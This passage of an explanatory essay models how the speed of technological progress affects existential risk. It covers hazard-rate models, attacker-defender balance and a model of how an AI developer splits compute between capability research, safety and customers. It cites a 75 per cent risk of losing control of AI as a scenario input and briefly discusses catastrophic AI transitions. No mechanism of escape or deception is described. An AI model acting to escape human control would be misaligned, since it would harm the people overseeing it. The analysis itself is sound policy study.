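One is that people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Let *A* be the level of technology and δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level. Adding up the hazard over time gives the same total as adding it up over levels of technology:

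total hazard = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. Each level adds to the total hazard its hazard rate divided by the speed of progress through it, and the chance of surviving is exp(−total hazard). Doubling the speed halves what each level adds, which is why doubling the speed of everything, including protection, reduced the risk in the opening example.

The other mechanism is wealth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society keeps a share *x* of the consumption that technology makes possible and gives up the rest for safety. In their main simulation, the hazard rate is proportional to *A* × *x*², where *A* is the level of technology. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if people keep consuming the same amount, *x* falls by half, and so does the hazard. In practice they would split the gain between consumption and safety.

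When *γ* is above 1 and governments choose well, the hazard rate rises at first and later falls. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, the rate reaches about 0.1 per cent a year by 2024 and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's simulated chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

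The hazard also falls very slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that it eventually declines by about 0.4 per cent a year, and so takes around 170 years to halve. Their mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect growth to deal with a danger expected in the next decade.

### When general acceleration fails to help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are careful about the limits of their result. Acceleration may do nothing for safety, or make things worse, in several situations:

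- **Protection doesn't speed up too.** They give an example in which technology raises the hazard, but safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)^1.5, the total over all future time is finite and people might survive. If faster technology makes it fall only in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)^0.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.
- **The world never becomes safe enough.** If the total hazard is infinite at any speed, catastrophe is certain anyway. Acceleration can then make it come sooner.
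- **Safety costs too much.** If people couldn't lower the hazard even by spending all the gains from growth on safety, getting richer wouldn't save them.
- **Governments choose badly.** The wealth mechanism assumes that they eventually spend as much on safety as the benefits justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little even by conventional standards.

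The most common of these problems in practice is probably that protection doesn't keep pace. Vaccine trials, new ventilation systems and international treaties take time, and general progress may barely speed them up.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that people can often change the speed of particular technologies, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk more than changing the speed of all research. Their result is a reason not to slow technology in general, but it is not an argument against slowing a few dangerous technologies. They say it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies either.

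John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful research from harmful research for long. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military secrecy worked for perhaps five years and that a division between the two kinds of research would break down within ten. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

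### One-off risks and yearly risks

The argument for speed also depends on what causes the danger. A nuclear arsenal creates a risk every year that it exists, which economists call a state risk. Turning on a new kind of machine for the first time may create a risk only once, which they call a transition risk.

Risks that accumulate over time call for different policies from risks taken once, when a technology is first used. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 63 per cent after a thousand years, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain unless the rate falls. But if a new machine has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when first turned on, developing it sooner doesn't reduce that chance, while never turning it on eliminates it.

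Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine both kinds of risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. Each level of technology then contributes risk in proportion to that speed raised to the power *ζ* − 1.

| Value of *ζ* | Effect of doubling the speed on the risk at each level |
|---|---|
| 0 (a pure state risk) | Halves |
| 1 (a fixed risk for each advance) | No change |
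| 2 (haste makes each advance riskier) | Doubles |

Jones also built a "Russian roulette" model, in which every advance carries the same chance of disaster however quickly it comes, so the only way to avoid the risk is to stop advancing. With *γ* above 1, the best policy is to stop once people are rich enough.

Good policy can make acceleration safer even when haste adds some risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *β* measures how strongly safety spending reduces the hazard. They warn that this result depends on safety measures that can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Safety cabinets don't meet this condition because every laboratory needs its own.

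AI probably carries both a one-time risk and a continuing one. Training a more capable system might cause a disaster the first time it is done, and people could misuse the finished system at any time afterwards. A short delay is most useful before a dangerous transition, provided somebody uses the time to make it safer.

### Does faster science favour defenders?

Clancy gives another reason speed might help. New technologies are expensive at first, so governments and large companies usually get them before small groups do. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so groups that do will tend to be small. Defenders will therefore tend to have newer tools than attackers.

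Suppose the stock of technological capabilities grows at a rate *g*, and small groups get each one *T* years after large organisations do. Let *s* be the share of capabilities that are useful for protection and *o* the share that are useful for attack. The ratio of the defenders' protective capabilities to the attackers' offensive ones is:

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

A higher growth rate raises this ratio because more inventions appear during the *T* years when only large organisations have them. If science slows down, small groups catch up.

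AI could weaken this advantage by giving small groups early access to some of the newer capabilities. The table shows the multiplier on *s*/*o* for an illustrative *T* of 20 years.

| Share of newer capabilities that AI opens to small groups | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.03 | 1.06 |

If AI gives everyone access to nearly every capability, faster science barely helps defenders. In that case, restricting small groups' access to the most dangerous capabilities would improve the balance between attack and defense more than doubling the growth rate would. This is an argument for schemes such as Project Glasswing.

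Clancy's model counts capabilities without weighting them by how much damage each one can do. Faster science increases the number of offensive capabilities as well as the ratio, and one new weapon could outweigh many protective inventions. Large organisations can also be attackers, as state biological weapons programmes have been.

In his broader study, Clancy examines whether faster science is worthwhile if it brings forward a period of engineered pandemics. The answer depends heavily on whose forecasts he uses. In a 2022 tournament, the answers of forecasters with good records on short-term questions implied a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction per year from these pandemics, while specialists' answers implied about 1 in 4,375. With the specialists' figure and Clancy's more realistic model of health, pausing science for a year would be better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than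 about 95 years of current global welfare. With the lower risk estimate, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

Clancy trusts the generalist forecasters more and puts the chance that faster science isn't worth its extinction risk at about 6 per cent. But he also calculates that if science merely brings the dangerous period forward by a year and doesn't help to end it, it would have to lower the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent to reduce the total risk. He estimates that a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by about 0.26 per cent. General progress would therefore have to be much better at preventing extinction than at preventing ordinary deaths, or researchers would have to work on protection deliberately.

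### Dividing an AI developer's computing power

The economic models treat technology as a whole, whereas *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI developer that has to divide its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and paying customers. This makes it possible to compare funding protection alone with funding it while also slowing the danger.

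At full speed, the developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. It takes 18 months to progress from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Gan's figure for the risk of losing control of AI during those 18 months, 75 per cent, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half of the hazard is a state risk, and the other half comes from the steps towards more capable models.

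Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later hazards, and half of the learning at the normal rate happens without dedicated computing power. A regulator wants to minimise the risk, but limits how much service customers lose and won't delay any advance by more than 12 months, because a rival might get ahead.

In the main case, customers can lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. If the developer takes computing power from customers to raise safety research's share to a constant 14.8 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. If it instead does most of the safety research early, the risk falls to 51.0 per cent, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger and customers lose less when computing power is taken from them before the models improve.

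How much it helps to also cut capability research depends on the budget and on what happens to the computing power that the research no longer needs at the end.

| Services customers may lose | Customers fund all extra safety | Research can be cut too; freed computing power can serve customers | Research can be cut too; freed computing power can't serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
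| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Slowing capability research adds almost nothing when the budget is small, but when the budget is large it can halve the remaining risk while delaying progress by about five months at most. Once customers have little left, taking more from them becomes very costly, so the developer does better to slow its research as well.

Slowing research gives people more time to learn about safety before each advance, but it also keeps them longer at each dangerous level. In the main case of Gan's model, the learning matters more. If safety research taught people nothing, moving computing power to it from capability research would raise the risk. Restraint therefore works in this model because people use the extra time to build protection.

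Where the computing power for extra safety should come from depends on how it is divided at the start. At the small budget, Gan finds that some should come from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 per cent of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and internal use. On those figures, slowing capability research looks better than rationing customers further.

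The exact risks deserve little weight, because Gan took them from judgements about a scenario instead of measuring them. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the best customer-funded plan reduces it to about 14 per cent, and the conclusion about who should pay stays the same. The model leaves out how rivals respond, and its deadline excludes a long halt of the kind Barnett and Scher want. It also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because that AI can help make its successors safe. In one test where the danger continues, a fixed plan with the small budget leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

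### Advanced AI as a protector against other risks

The hope that advanced AI will make later technologies safer goes back to Bostrom's 2002 argument that superintelligence should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. On this view, AI is a safemaking technology, but the transition to it carries a large risk of its own.

Clancy describes a similar possibility for biology. AI might eventually produce defences that end the threat of engineered pandemics. Speeding up biology first could give terrorists new weapons before those defences exist, whereas developing AI first would avoid this.

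Whether delaying advanced AI lowers the total risk depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI carries a one-off 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, other dangers add 0.2 per cent a year until it arrives, and a safe AI then removes them. The total risk is 11.8 per cent if AI arrives in 10 years and 18.6 per cent if it arrives in 50. If people use the extra 40 years to cut the risk from AI to 2 per cent, the total after waiting falls to 11.3 per cent. Waiting is better as long as it brings AI's own risk below about 2.5 per cent.

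The yearly risk matters just as much. At the specialists' rate in Clancy's study, engineered pandemics would add only about 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk over those 40 years. If they were the only other danger, waiting would reduce the total risk even if it lowered the risk from AI by just one percentage point. Nuclear war, unknown technologies and the deaths that earlier AI could have prevented would all weaken the case for waiting. But hurrying AI to escape other existential risks makes sense only if those risks are high or extra time would do little to make AI safer.

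The example also assumes that a safe AI would remove the other dangers. If Nielsen is right that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, its arrival could raise the yearly risk. A system that reliably did what its owner wanted would not prevent this if some owners wanted to attack. For AI to protect everyone, defenders would have to benefit more from it than attackers, or somebody would have to control who could use it. Such control is a form of restraint, and Buterin worries that whoever held it might never give it up.

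Buterin proposes building AI tools that people direct, rather than highly autonomous agents. Later, he would connect people and machines more closely, for example through brain-computer interfaces. Tools that find software flaws or help design vaccines can already provide some of the protection Bostrom hoped for, without anyone building a superintelligence first.
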